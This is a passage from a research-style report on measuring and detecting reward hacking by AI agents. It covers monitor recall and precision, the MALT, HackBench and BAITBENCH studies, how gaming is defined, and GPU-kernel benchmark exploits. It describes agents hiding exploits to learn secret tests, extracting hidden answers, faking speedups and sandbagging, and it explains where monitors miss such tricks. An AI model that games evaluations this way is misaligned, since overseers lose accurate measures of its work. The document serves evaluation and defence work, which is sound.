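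This process produced the 0.7% figure for o3, which applies to an earlier version than the one OpenAI released. Human review removes false alarms, but it can't recover gamed runs that the monitor never flagged. To gauge how many there were, METR ran both the monitor and its search for high scores on a set of RE-Bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both methods found the same two gamed runs. The monitor alone found two more, and the score search alone found one.

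The monitor therefore found four of the five known cases. It caught two of the three runs that the score search had found. If it caught two-thirds of all gamed runs, its four finds imply a total of six, so one run escaped both methods. This rough estimate is based on very few runs and is probably too low, because both methods easily find blatant exploits that succeed. METR says the true amount of gaming may be significantly higher than it reported, and that it did very little work on the monitor's prompt.

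### Whether the model's reasoning helps

Models such as o3 reason in writing before they act, but developers often keep this reasoning private. In a pilot with OpenAI, METR wrote a classifier that read the task instructions, the reasoning and the model's output, and estimated how likely they were to contain gaming. OpenAI ran the classifier on 2,752 queries that METR had previously made to o3, then gave METR the 15 highest-scoring cases and 10 random cases from the rest.

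METR's reviewers confirmed that the flagged reasoning discussed gaming. It was very similar to what o3 had written in its visible output, so in these cases the private reasoning confirmed the gaming but wasn't needed to find it. The pilot can't show how much gaming the classifier missed. Even if all 10 random cases were honest, that would only rule out, with 95% confidence, a gaming rate above about 26% among the remaining 2,737 queries.

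A larger test needs transcripts that people have already labelled. METR built the MALT dataset for this purpose, with 10,919 transcripts from 21 models on 403 tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of them and found that 1,014 were benign and 1,676 showed behaviour that could distort an evaluation. METR presumes that the other 8,229 are benign but estimates that 6% of those labels are wrong. It therefore tests monitors only on the reviewed transcripts.

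In most of the problematic runs (1,505), METR had prompted the model to misbehave, mainly by sandbagging, which means deliberately performing badly. Only 103 runs contain unprompted gaming.

The best monitor had an AUROC of 0.96 for detecting gaming. AUROC is the chance that a monitor gives a random gamed run a higher score than a random honest one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gets 1. With the threshold set to flag 5% of honest runs, the best monitors caught 80–90% of problematic runs.

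Access to the agent's reasoning made little difference to how well monitors detected gaming but was important for detecting sandbagging. METR's explanation is that an agent has to carry out an exploit somewhere, usually in its code, whereas a deliberate failure can look just like an unintentional one. METR also had a language model rewrite the reasoning to make it shorter, vaguer or multilingual, and the monitors did about as well as before.

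These results may overstate how well the monitors work. METR found many of the natural examples by looking for strange scores or searching for words such as "cheating", "exploit" and "hack". An agent that writes "hack" in its transcript is easier for a monitor to catch than one that games the task without comment.

Other data gives a somewhat lower figure. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) compared a language-model judge with a small detector trained on transcripts from the Terminal-Wrench collection. When each flagged 5% of honest runs, the judge caught 71.3% of gamed runs and the detector caught 83.0%, with the detector costing about one ten-thousandth as much per transcript. Their AUROCs were almost the same, at 0.951 for the judge and 0.947 for the detector. An auditor who can tolerate only a few false alarms should therefore ask for recall at that false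 positive rate, because AUROC averages over thresholds the auditor would never use.

### When gaming is rare, most flags are wrong

Suppose a monitor with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate reads 10,000 runs, of which 0.7% were gamed, as METR found for o3. The recall and false positive rate are assumptions taken from the favourable end of the MALT results, and nobody measured them on o3's HCAST runs.

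- Of the 70 gamed runs, the monitor flags 63.
- Of the 9,930 honest runs, it flags about 497.

That makes 560 flags, of which 63, or about 11%, are correct. Reviewers would have to clear eight honest runs for each gamed one they confirmed. The monitor is still useful, because reviewers would find 90% of the gaming by reading 5.6% of the runs. But an auditor who skipped the review and reported the share of flagged runs as the gaming rate would overstate it eightfold, at 5.6%.

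Improving recall barely changes precision. A monitor that caught all 70 gamed runs would have a precision of 12%. Reducing the false positive rate from 5% to 1% instead would raise precision to 39%, and reducing it to about 0.6% would make half the flags correct. Establishing a rate that low requires a large test, because a monitor that flags none of 100 honest runs could still have an actual false positive rate of almost 3%.

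The frequency of gaming has an even larger effect, and it varies widely between models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports tests by the AI safety firm Gray Swan in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed 0.8% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash gamed 62.8%. The table applies the assumed 90% recall to three gaming rates.

| Share of runs gamed | Precision with 5% false positives | Precision with 1% false positives |
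|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 11% | 39% |
| 10% | 67% | 91% |
| 62.8% | 97% | 99% |

The same monitor's flags could therefore be nearly always right for one model and nearly always wrong for another. Its precision on a test set with many gamed runs is a poor guide to its precision in ordinary use.

### Telling gaming from honest failure

A monitor's false positive rate also depends on which honest runs it reads. Honest failures are harder than honest successes to distinguish from gaming, because the agent may have made mistakes that leave its score higher than its work deserves.

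Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, built a test around this problem. An agent has to check a set of orders against delivery records, and its visible score is the share of orders on its list that it has marked complete. The software lets it remove orders from the list or mark an order complete without checking it. In an example with six orders, three runs all have a visible score of 100%, although each agent dealt correctly with only three orders:

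| What the agent did | Visible score | Correct orders | Score after undoing any manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked on all six but made mistakes in three | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Checked three and marked all six complete | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Checked three and removed the others from the list | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The last column distinguishes the runs. Kezendirane's software replays each run, reverses the manipulation in the final state and recalculates the score. This procedure leaves mistakes unchanged, so the honest agent keeps its 100%. The monitors don't receive these recalculated scores.

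In this example, a monitor that compared only the agents' final reports could easily suspect the wrong agent. The honest agent's report overstates its accuracy, while the report of the agent that removed three orders is literally true. The log of actions shows the removals.

Kezendirane used 60 runs by a small Llama model to test whether monitors can use the log. Fourteen of the runs included an attempt at gaming, and 35 were honest failures. The researcher also tried a fuller version of the log that showed what each action had changed, such as which required order was no longer on the list. This should have made the monitors' job easier because it nearly revealed the answer.

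| Monitor and definition of gaming | Gaming caught: log | Honest failures flagged: log | Gaming caught: fuller log | Honest failures flagged: fuller log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, two named actions | 10 of 14 | 10 of 35 | 13 of 14 | 20 of 35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, two named actions | 10 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 6 of 14 | 1 of 35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, effect on the score | 11 of 14 | 3 of 35 | 9 of 14 | 1 of 35 |

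The fuller log didn't help either model overall. Llama caught three more gamed runs but doubled its false alarms, and Gemini caught fewer gamed runs. When Llama's prompt was reworded to define gaming by its effect on the score, it flagged none of the honest failures but caught only 4 of the 14 gamed runs from the fuller log.

Gemini separated gaming from failure much better than the Llama model did. It also completed the task in 9 of 10 runs, against 2 of 10 for Llama, but the models differ in many other ways, so task ability may not explain the difference. The result is also imprecise because there were only 14 gamed runs. In Kezendirane's main test of Gemini, the AUROC for distinguishing gaming from honest failures with inflated scores was 0.80, with a 95% interval from 0.66 to 0.93.

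In a later study with another small agent, the Llama monitor flagged 77 of 162 honest failures and 39 of 113 honest successes. In nearly all those failures, the agent had done more correct work than its score showed, so inflated scores did not trigger most of the false alarms. The monitor seems to have been prone to flagging ordinary work.

A simple program that looked for the two known tricks caught all 14 gamed runs with one false alarm. It was this accurate partly because it applied the same rules that Kezendirane used to label attempts. Still, an auditor who already knows about a trick can often write a simple, exact test for it and use the monitor to look for others.

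The monitors were much less reliable at catching a trick that none of their prompts mentioned. Suppose an agent completes two of four required orders correctly, for a score of 50%. If it adds two orders that nobody asked for and completes those too, its score rises to four of six, or 67%. Gemini flagged none of 25 such runs. Its explanations usually described the extra orders accurately but didn't identify them as raising the score, even when its instructions defined manipulation as anything that raises the score without real progress.

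Given the ordinary log and the prompt that named two actions, the Llama monitor flagged all 25 and none of 25 similar honest failures. But each explanation falsely described the agent as removing required orders. A reviewer who checked only that claim would find it false and might clear the run. Reviewers should therefore treat the flag and the explanation as separate evidence.

### Finding the command that did it

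Kezendirane's runs are short, with at most 30 actions. Transcripts of AI research are much longer, and if a monitor only flags that gaming occurred somewhere in a million characters, the reviewer still has to do most of the work of finding it. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether monitors can point to the exact command. Its benchmark, HackBench, has 169 transcripts, all containing gaming, from 13 machine-learning research tasks. The median transcript has 264 commands, only one of which is part of the gaming.

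In 41 of the transcripts, the agent had gamed the task unprompted. The other 128 were ordinary transcripts into which a language model, GLM-5.2, inserted gaming commands. It then changed later outputs to match. For example, if an inserted command altered a file, the transcript showed the new contents when the agent next opened that file. Two other models checked the edited transcripts, and people decided the cases where the models disagreed. The researchers inserted gaming because agents rarely gamed the tasks when their instructions prohibited it, and the natural examples covered few types of gaming.

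A monitor that reads the transcript can catch cheating that a check on the size of a gain would miss. In one example, an agent that had to increase a language model's output speed returned dummy text whenever it detected the benchmark. The measured speed rose from 844 to 1,238 tokens per second, a 47% gain that would not look suspicious.

Li and colleagues compared the commands that each monitor listed with the correct ones. Precision here is the share of listed commands that were part of the gaming, and recall is the share of gaming commands that the monitor listed. Their harmonic mean, F1, is

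F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the gaming was a single command and the monitor listed it plus one that wasn't gaming, precision is 50%, recall is 100% and F1 is 67%. The researchers calculated all three for each transcript, then averaged each one across transcripts.

| Monitor | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.9% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Muse Wonder | 61.5% | 67.9% | 65.0% |
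| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.0% | 54.8% | 68.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 32.3% | 37.4% | 33.0% |

Different kinds of error could produce Claude Opus 5's average F1 of about 65%, so the score doesn't mean that it missed 35% of the gamed runs. The monitor might have found every command but usually added a false one, or it might have been perfect on 65% of the transcripts and useless on the others. The first would be much better for a reviewer, since reading two commands takes little longer than reading one.

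GLM-5.2 came last of the eight monitors even though it had written the inserted commands. The natural examples may favour GPT-5.6 Sol, because the researchers used it to find candidates, and the benchmark leaves out any gaming it missed in that search. HackBench contains no honest runs, so it can't provide a false positive rate for them, and its results can't replace the assumed rates in the base-rate calculation.

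Long transcripts are also harder to monitor. Kezendirane cites a study by Martin and Roger, who found that leading models miss subtly dangerous actions 2–30 times as often when 800,000 tokens of harmless activity come first. To search for natural gaming, Li and colleagues split each transcript into eight parts, which gave the highest recall in their pilot. But splitting may hide an exploit that is spread over several parts, none of which looks suspicious alone.

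### Giving the judges a second score

A monitor can also receive evidence from outside the transcript. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave agents three kinds of prediction task in which a shortcut raised the public test score but was useless on held-out data. In one, each row of data belonged to an entity, such as a user, and the same entities appeared in the training and public test sets. An agent could look up an entity's earlier values instead of learning to predict them. The lookup didn't work on the held-out data, which contained only new entities.

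Two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, assessed 1,258 runs by seven agents. For each run, they saw which files the agent read and wrote, its calls to the scoring program, its final code, its written summary, and its recomputed scores on the public and held-out data. On average, they classified 57.1% of the runs as gaming.

The two judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude, agreed on 93.6% of the runs. They agreed on only 86.4% of runs for a task whose labels were coin flips, where no honest method could do better than 50% on new data. Since both usually found no gaming on this task, they would have agreed on about 72% of its runs by chance. GPT-5.4 flagged 21.0% of these runs and Claude 11.7%, apparently because they differed on how large a gain could be luck.

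Two judges can also agree often while making the same mistakes. People labelled 31 runs without seeing the judges' answers, concentrating on difficult cases. Each judge matched the human label in 19 of the 25 cases with clear answers (76%). The judges agreed with each other in 23 of those 25 cases, and their shared answer matched the human label in 18 of the 23 (78%). Both percentages would probably be higher on a random sample, but the five shared errors show that a second judge can't replace human review.

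The held-out scores clearly separated the runs classified as gaming from the others. On the tasks scored by prediction error, the median gap between public and held-out error was 1.005 for the first group and 0.012 for the second. But the judges had seen those scores, so the difference shows that their decisions were consistent with the evidence without independently confirming that they were right.

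### Intent, attempt or effect

Some disagreements arise because people define gaming differently. In one METR task, agents had to build a system for solving programming-contest problems. They often wrongly assumed that the answers were available and wrote code to read them. METR counted this as gaming because it looked like a habit the model had learned from gaming in training, but acknowledged that trying to read answers that don't exist may not be cheating.

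An auditor could count the attempt as a hit because the agent might have used the answers if they had existed. But the attempt did not affect the score, and the agent may have believed that the task provided the answers for its use. The hit rate depends on whether the auditor defines a hit by the agent's intent, its attempt or the effect on the score.

A definition by intent depends on what the agent happens to write. Prasad and colleagues had another language model read the agents' own explanations in the 681 runs that both judges had classified as gaming. Stricter requirements for evidence of intent reduce the rate sharply:

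| What counts as a hit | Runs | Share of all 1,258 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges classified the submission as gaming | 681 | 54% |
| The agent also identified the shortcut or questioned its validity | 404 | 32% |
| The agent explicitly questioned its validity | 113 | 9% |

Such a rate can rise even when behaviour stays the same. Prasad and colleagues repeated their tasks with a warning against invalid shortcuts. Among matched pairs of runs that were gamed both with and without the warning, the share in which the agent explicitly questioned its method rose from 9.7% to 26.5%. If the definition of gaming required this admission, the measured rate in these pairs would have almost tripled, even though both runs in every pair were gamed.

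Counting attempts avoids having to infer what the agent was thinking, but it can make a task look much more compromised than its scores are. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report by the AI safety research institute MIRI, describes an analysis of BrowseComp, a test of web research. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and looked for the answers online, but only 2 of these 18 attempts succeeded. In Kezendirane's first study, attempts and successes were closer in number, with 12 of 14 attempts raising the score.

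*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as gaming only if it scores highly and the developers or users didn't intend it. By this definition, METR's agents that looked for nonexistent answers did not game the task. In one of the study's tests, a file that should contain an article to summarize is empty. An agent that invents a summary is gaming only if the summary passes the check and doesn't mention that the article was missing.

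Defining gaming by its effect can also exclude clear rule violations. In the coin-flip task in *BAITBENCH*, agents often read the test labels and used them to choose between models, which their instructions prohibited. The judges had instructions to count this only if the submitted solution benefited from it. Prasad and colleagues found gaming in only 16.3% of runs on this task, but a count of attempts would have been higher.

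Faulty tasks complicate every definition of gaming. Gabor and colleagues saw much more gaming on contest problems whose tests accepted only an arbitrary or incorrect answer, where hard-coding that answer may have been the only way to pass. The agent acted deliberately and raised its score, but people disagree about what it should have done instead.

Correcting a leaderboard and estimating a model's tendency to cheat require different definitions of cheating. A monitor can therefore report an attempt, its effect on the result, and any evidence of intent separately, so that readers can calculate the rate they need.

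When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

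METR summarizes a model's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long people need for it, that the model completes half the time. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on how it treated the runs with cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
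| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Counting a successful exploit as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Counting every attempt as a failure may be too harsh, since a model that tries a shortcut and then solves the task properly would also fail. Leaving the attempts out avoids both errors, but doing so removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

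## Confirming or clearing a flagged result

A suspicious speedup may be genuine, or it may come from a lucky measurement, an answer left in memory, a quirk of the test inputs or a slow baseline. Reviewers can separate these explanations by changing one condition at a time and measuring again.

| Test | Ruled out if the speedup survives | Still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Run it again in a new process | A lucky measurement; results left over from earlier runs | A shortcut inside the submission |
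| Run the submission before the reference | Reuse of the reference's output | Answers that the submission stores itself |
| Change the input values | Dependence on the tested values | Tuning for the tested sizes |
| Change the input sizes and time it again | Dependence on the tested sizes | Special cases for other sizes the agent guessed |
| Use a stronger baseline | A slow comparison | Missing work |
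| Read the code | Visible shortcuts, such as a kernel that nothing calls | Faults that appear only when the code runs |

Failing one of these tests doesn't prove gaming, because honest bugs can also depend on particular inputs or on what is in memory.

### Repeating the measurement

When repeating a measurement, the reviewer should compare the outputs as well as the runtimes. The startup Wafer found a kernel for AMD chips that requested more fast on-chip memory than was available. The kernel read past the end of its allotment instead of stopping with an error, and the data stored there changed between runs. A check with an error tolerance can miss small changes, so Wafer requires the outputs to match bit for bit, and it clears cached memory between runs. Some legitimate kernels will also fail this check because their rounding varies slightly from run to run.

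Changing the order of execution exposed a well-known false result. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models to write and refine kernels, and reported that one kernel was 150× as fast as PyTorch. When an outside user tested the kernel, it ran about 3× slower than PyTorch. It passed the correctness check only when the reference ran first and left its answer in memory.

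The amended version of *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system had found a "memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let a small percentage of kernels avoid the correctness check. Sakana AI apologized and tightened its harness. Before the announcement, it had already thrown out some early results because the system reused answers from an earlier PyTorch run, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025).

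### Changing the input values

KernelBench-Verified, the stricter protocol from Zhang and colleagues, runs each kernel on four versions of the benchmark's inputs: the original numbers, and the same numbers multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. A kernel that fails on any version counts as incorrect and is excluded from the speed results. Larger numbers can overflow, and very small ones expose mistakes near zero. Negative inputs caused the most failures, and the 374× ReLU kernel was among those that failed on them.

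Some of these failures are ordinary bugs. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that calculated a variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. This formula is mathematically exact, but on a computer it loses accuracy when the two terms are nearly equal. For example, numbers with a mean of 1,000 and a variance of 1 give terms of 1,000,001 and 1,000,000, which differ only in the seventh digit, and a 32-bit floating-point number holds only about seven digits. The kernel's error was below 0.0001 on the original inputs but reached 0.236 on the tripled ones, against a tolerance of 0.001. The formula doesn't treat the test inputs differently from any others, and programmers make the same mistake.

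New input values don't help if the checker accepts almost any output. In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) found that an all-zero output passes KernelBench's check on 4 of 60 single-operation tasks. The check allows a fixed absolute error, so zeros pass whenever the correct answers are small enough. Softmax, for example, turns a list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1, so the outputs for a list of 100,000 numbers average 0.00001, however the inputs are scaled. A reviewer can test for this weakness by giving the checker an array of zeros as the output.

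A stricter tolerance can reject honest kernels and distort the average speedup. When Zhang and colleagues lowered the tolerance from 0.001 to 0.0001, the share of single-operation tasks that GPT-5.5 solved fell from 99% to 83%, and its average speedup rose from 0.90× to 1.25× even though its kernels were no faster. The stricter limit mostly excluded tasks that add up long lists of numbers, where honest kernels have larger rounding errors and tended to be slow.

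### Giving the baseline the same advantages

GPT-5.5's average speedup across all of KernelBench fell from 1.43× to 0.88× when Zhang and colleagues added the three altered sets of inputs and let PyTorch use TF32. The averages are geometric means, based on the fastest correct kernel from five attempts at each task. None of the seven models they tested matched PyTorch on average under the new protocol.

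Most of the fall came from the fairer baseline. The shares below use a logarithmic scale, which treats a drop from 2× to 1× the same as one from 1× to 0.5×. On tasks that chain several operations, TF32 accounted for about 95% of the fall. On single operations, the extra inputs lowered the average from 1.37× to 1.17×, and TF32 then lowered it to 0.90×, so the baseline's share was about 62%. Weighted by the number of tasks, these results suggest the baseline caused about five-sixths of the overall fall, assuming the extra inputs did not change GPT-5.5's average on whole networks.

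The remaining sixth is an upper limit on the effect of exposed shortcuts, because kernels with unintentional bugs also failed on the new inputs. A single extreme kernel can account for much of that sixth. The ReLU kernel alone raised GPT-5.5's average on single operations by about 6%.

Zhang and colleagues also counted how many tasks each change affected. They counted a task as affected by the baseline change if TF32 cut at least one model's speedup by half or more, and as affected by the input change if at least one model's kernel passed the original test but failed a new one.

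| Type of task | Baseline only | Inputs only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 16 | 26 | 0 | 58 |
| Short sequences of operations | 32 | 2 | 5 | 61 |
| Whole neural networks | 5 | 1 | 1 | 43 |

TF32 speeds up only matrix multiplications and similar operations, which dominate the longer tasks. Wrong answers on new inputs were much more common in simple operations such as ReLU, where a shortcut is easy to find.

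If the slow baseline explains most of the fall, the models should do better in BF16, a number format where PyTorch uses the chip's fastest arithmetic units by default. Zhang and colleagues tested this and found that GPT-5.5's average speedup on chained operations was 1.63×, which suggests its kernels contained real improvements. But it solved only 84.5% of these tasks in BF16, compared with 99% in FP32.

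PyTorch can also compile a program before running it, which often, but not always, makes it faster. In *The AI CUDA Engineer*, the median speedup on single operations was 1.13× over ordinary PyTorch and 2.53× over the compiled version, so compiling usually made the baseline slower. On whole networks the order reversed, with medians of 1.29× and 0.92×. A reviewer should therefore time both versions and use the faster one as the baseline for each task.

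### Changing the sizes and other settings

*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) reports that about 30% of winning kernels fail outside the conditions they were tuned for. Three models wrote kernels for 22 scientific and cryptographic tasks on an Apple M1 Pro. In each round, the model proposed a new version, and the harness kept it if it scored better on a few known configurations, such as particular input sizes. After the last round, the harness tested the final kernel on one configuration not used in the search. Of the 53 kernels that beat the starting version by at least 5% on the known configurations, 16 gave wrong answers or lost their advantage on the new one.

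Gallego had a language model work out why each of the 16 failed, then reviewed its conclusions:

| Reason for failure | Kernels | Example: speedup on known and new configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Special tuning for the known configurations | 9 | 8.14×, then 0.90× |
| Wrong answers in code that the search never ran | 2 | 36.5×, then incorrect |
| A method suited only to the known data or sizes | 3 | 6.87×, then 1.02× |
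| No room for improvement on the new configuration | 2 | 1.26×, then 1.00× |

In the 8.14× example, every known configuration used polynomials of degree 2. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a fast path for that degree, which it described as "the benchmark case", and left the general path slow. In the 1.26× example, the starting kernel already ran at 97% of the hardware limit on the new configuration, so no kernel could have been much faster, and the failure is not evidence against the one being tested.

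The 30% figure is therefore not a rate of gaming, because it includes the two harmless failures and leaves out four kernels that passed with a special case for the supposedly hidden configuration, which the task description had named. Adding these four to the first two rows of the table gives 15 of 53, or 28%, which is close to 30% only by coincidence. Gallego then ran new searches on these tasks, with and without the names. Four special cases appeared only when the models saw the names. On one task, removing the name lowered GPT-5.5's speedup on the hidden configuration from 2.31× to 0.68×. On another, GPT-5.5 wrote a special case for the hidden configuration without seeing its name, because it is a standard size in cryptography. That kernel was well tuned for every size it covered, so its speedup carried over.

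The sample is small and comes from one chip, with one search per model and task. With 16 failures in 53, the true rate could plausibly be between 20% and 44%. The reasons are also partly a matter of judgment. A second language model, which did not see the first one's answers, gave the same classification in 15 of 21 cases and matched it on whether the kernel was gamed or harmless in 18.

The most demanding test is to put the kernel into the program that needs it. *FastKernels* (2026) did this with kernels for running language models and other networks. Speedups of up to 6.6× shrank to at most 1.25× for the whole program, and only 20% of the winning sets of kernels ran correctly without changes. The incorrect results deserve investigation, but the smaller speedups are not a sign of gaming. Agarwal and colleagues found that language models spend 80–86% of their runtime in matrix multiplications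 and attention, for which they already use highly tuned code. Honest improvements to the rest would realistically speed up the whole program by about 1%.

### Reading the code

Both model judges flagged six of the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch under Zhang and colleagues' protocol. Manual review upheld four of those flags and cleared the other two kernels, although the paper sometimes refers to all six as hacks. The false alarms arose partly because the judges were asked whether a kernel would work for any input size, while the benchmark allows kernels tuned for the given size.

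The four upheld cases are less clear than the label suggests:

- **A loss function, 8.3×.** Kimi K2.6's kernel matched each row of predictions with the wrong target. Averaging over a billion random entries hid the mistake. Correct indexing would have been about as fast, so this looks like a bug.
- **A running product, 4.3×.** GPT-5.5's kernel stopped multiplying once the product reached zero. The test numbers lay between 0 and 1, so the product became too small to represent after about 150 of the 32,768 steps.
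- **A normalization, 1.1×.** Gemini 3 Flash replaced a calculated length with a constant. The two are equal unless one of the groups in the data is empty, which did not happen with the test inputs.
- **A recurrent network, 1.02×.** Claude Sonnet 4.6 started the network from zeros instead of random numbers. After 512 steps, the difference was below the tolerance.

For the running product, Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as a judge, wrongly objected that the kernel would give incorrect answers for inputs of 1 or more. The kernel keeps multiplying until the product reaches zero, and the product then stays at zero for any finite input, so the answers are right whether or not it gets there. Only the speedup depends on the test numbers. Tripled inputs would have shown that dependence, because they make the product grow, but Zhang and colleagues dropped that version for this task when the reference produced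 infinite or undefined values. In Gallego's classification, the kernel would probably count as a method suited only to the known data.

Requiring the judges to agree can also discard correct flags. GPT-5.5 alone flagged 34 kernels, mostly over unusual inputs such as undefined values. Claude alone flagged eight, which the paper describes as incorrect simplifications whose errors stayed within the tolerance. If that description is right, the agreement rule discarded eight correct flags.

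Zhang and colleagues then hid the test inputs from the models and had them write the four kernels again. None of the new versions had the old fault. Hiding the inputs may be a good precaution, but this result is weak evidence that seeing them caused the faults, because a model can write a different kernel on each attempt. The paper doesn't report what happened when the models tried again with the inputs visible.

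Some faults are nearly impossible to find by reading. One of Gallego's incorrect kernels contained a constant that was off by 5 in about 8.6 billion. In another case, Opus 4.7 rewrote a shared routine that the known configuration used three times per thread and the new configuration used 15 times. With so many copies, the kernel ran out of fast storage and fell to 0.34× the original speed. The code contained no special case for a reader to notice.

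A study of kernel repair shows that careful reading can change the verdict on a flagged result. *Don't Regenerate, Debug* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent that repaired kernels with a system that wrote new ones from scratch, using 27 kernels for Huawei's Ascend chips that ran but gave wrong answers. An automatic scanner looked for submissions that passed by having ordinary library code do the computation. It labelled 12 candidates as cheating, even though they passed all the numerical tests.

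All 12 flagged results were legitimate. The scanner looked for the code that launches a kernel in one particular place and missed other valid arrangements. It also wrongly flagged library calls that only checked an array's shape or reserved memory. The researchers resolved these cases with one written criterion, applied to both systems. They followed the program from its entry point to the kernel launch and rejected it only if something other than the kernel, such as library code or a stored answer, did the required computation.

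The same review confirmed one violation, in a candidate produced by the repair agent. The candidate matched the reference in every test case, so numerical tests could not have exposed the violation. If the scanner also flagged this candidate, only 1 of its 13 flags was correct.

Eleven of the 12 false alarms came from the system that wrote new kernels. Leaving them flagged would have increased the repair agent's lead from 25.9 to 33.3 percentage points. The review is more credible because it reduced the advantage of the researchers' own method.

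### Where specialization ends

Zhang and colleagues appear to disagree with Gallego about tuning for known sizes. They consider it standard practice, so they change the values of the inputs but keep the sizes the same. One of the two kernels they cleared processes exactly 64 channels, and fixing that number lets the compiler expand the loop and keep intermediate values in the chip's fastest storage. The kernel is 2.2× as fast as PyTorch.

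Gallego treats a fast path for known sizes as a failure if it leaves other sizes slow. But Gallego's tasks explicitly require kernels that work for any settings they receive at run time, while KernelBench gives one size for each task. Gallego also accepts special cases if all of them are well tuned. One kernel had a separate path for each of three permitted settings, and its speedup carried over to the hidden configuration.

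Zhang and colleagues argue that changing the sizes would miss shortcuts like the ReLU one, because that kernel switches to correct code at any other size. This is true if the test checks only correctness, but timing the kernel at a new size would show that the 374× speedup had vanished. Gallego recommends timing because eight of the nine specially tuned kernels in the study ran slower than the starting version on the new configuration, although all nine gave correct answers there.

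A legitimately tuned kernel may also slow down at a new size, so the reviewer must still check whether it does all the work at the size it was built for. If it does, the speedup is real but applies only to that size, and the reviewer should state this in the report. A kernel meant for wider use should reject sizes it can't handle. The 64-channel kernel, for example, would skip any channels beyond the 64th without warning.

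A similar test works for number formats. If the reviewer runs the baseline in the submission's format and the gain disappears, the format was responsible, and the task's rules determine whether that is acceptable. Using fewer bits is sometimes necessary to match the reference. Sun, Wu and colleagues describe a kernel for running totals that failed because it kept intermediate results in FP32, while Huawei's reference rounded to FP16 after every step. The kernel passed once it rounded the same way.

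Library code is harder to judge because many good submissions combine it with new kernels. For one five-step task in BF16, GPT-5.5 used NVIDIA's library for the matrix multiplication and merged the other four steps into a single kernel, for a speedup of 1.70×. The result is useful and shows some skill at writing kernels, but not at writing matrix multiplications. Scaling Intelligence Lab counts submissions that only call the library as gaming, while Hari and colleagues reject them under a separate category. The separate category makes sense because the answer may be correct and the speedup real. Someone who only wants a faster program can accept such a submission, but it shouldn't count towards a measurement of a model's ability to write kernels.

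## Combining the checks and acting on what they find

The checks differ in how much time and money they take. A computer can compare a runtime with the hardware bound, or one hash with another, in a fraction of a second. A language model costs money for every transcript it reads, and a person may need minutes or hours. At ten minutes per run, a reviewer would need about 1,670 hours to read 10,000 runs. If faster checks left only 600 runs to read, the reviewer would need 100 hours.

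In METR's search of o3's HCAST runs, people read only the runs that the monitor had flagged. False alarms therefore did little harm, but gamed runs that the monitor missed were not reviewed.

Tehrani and colleagues run their checks in sequence instead, and a submission must pass both. A program first rejects any submission without a custom kernel, then a language model reads the rest. The model's prompt lists the known kinds of gaming and adds an "unknown_category" label for anything new. The model can catch gaming that the program missed, but either check could wrongly reject an honest submission. Running the program first also saves less computation than it might seem to. If 3% of submissions are gamed and the program rejects all of them, the model still has to read the other 97%.

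Checks don't always run in order of how much compute they take. Lin and colleagues have a language model read every submission before the harness runs it. Running the code also takes a lot of compute, since measuring one of their kernels requires 150 timed runs for each of about 16 input sizes. Reading it first also means that code written to tamper with the harness can be caught before it does any damage.

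A second check helps only if it catches gamed runs that the first one misses. Suppose two checks each catch 80 of 100 gamed runs. If they miss the same 20, using both still catches only 80. If their misses are unrelated, they catch 96, because the second finds 80% of the 20 that the first missed. A second check can also add false alarms. If each check flags 5% of honest runs, the two together flag between 5% and 10%.

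Checks that use different evidence are less likely to miss the same gamed results. A submission that secretly calls a library passes a runtime check because its runtime is plausible, but the profiler's log contains the library's name. Two language models reading the same material make a weaker pair because they can make the same errors, as the judges in *BAITBENCH* did.

### Estimating what two methods both missed

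The rough estimate that one gamed run escaped both the score search and the monitor comes from METR's comparison of the two on runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New):

| | Monitor found it | Monitor missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Score search found it | 2 | 1 |
| Score search missed it | 2 | Unknown |

Biologists fill in the unknown cell with a method called capture-recapture. To count the fish in a lake, they catch some, mark them, put them back and later catch some more. If half of the second catch has marks, they infer that they marked about half of all the fish.

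Here the score search "marked" three gamed runs. Two of the monitor's four finds were among them, so the score search seems to have found about half of all the gamed runs:

estimated total = 3 × 4 ÷ 2 = 6

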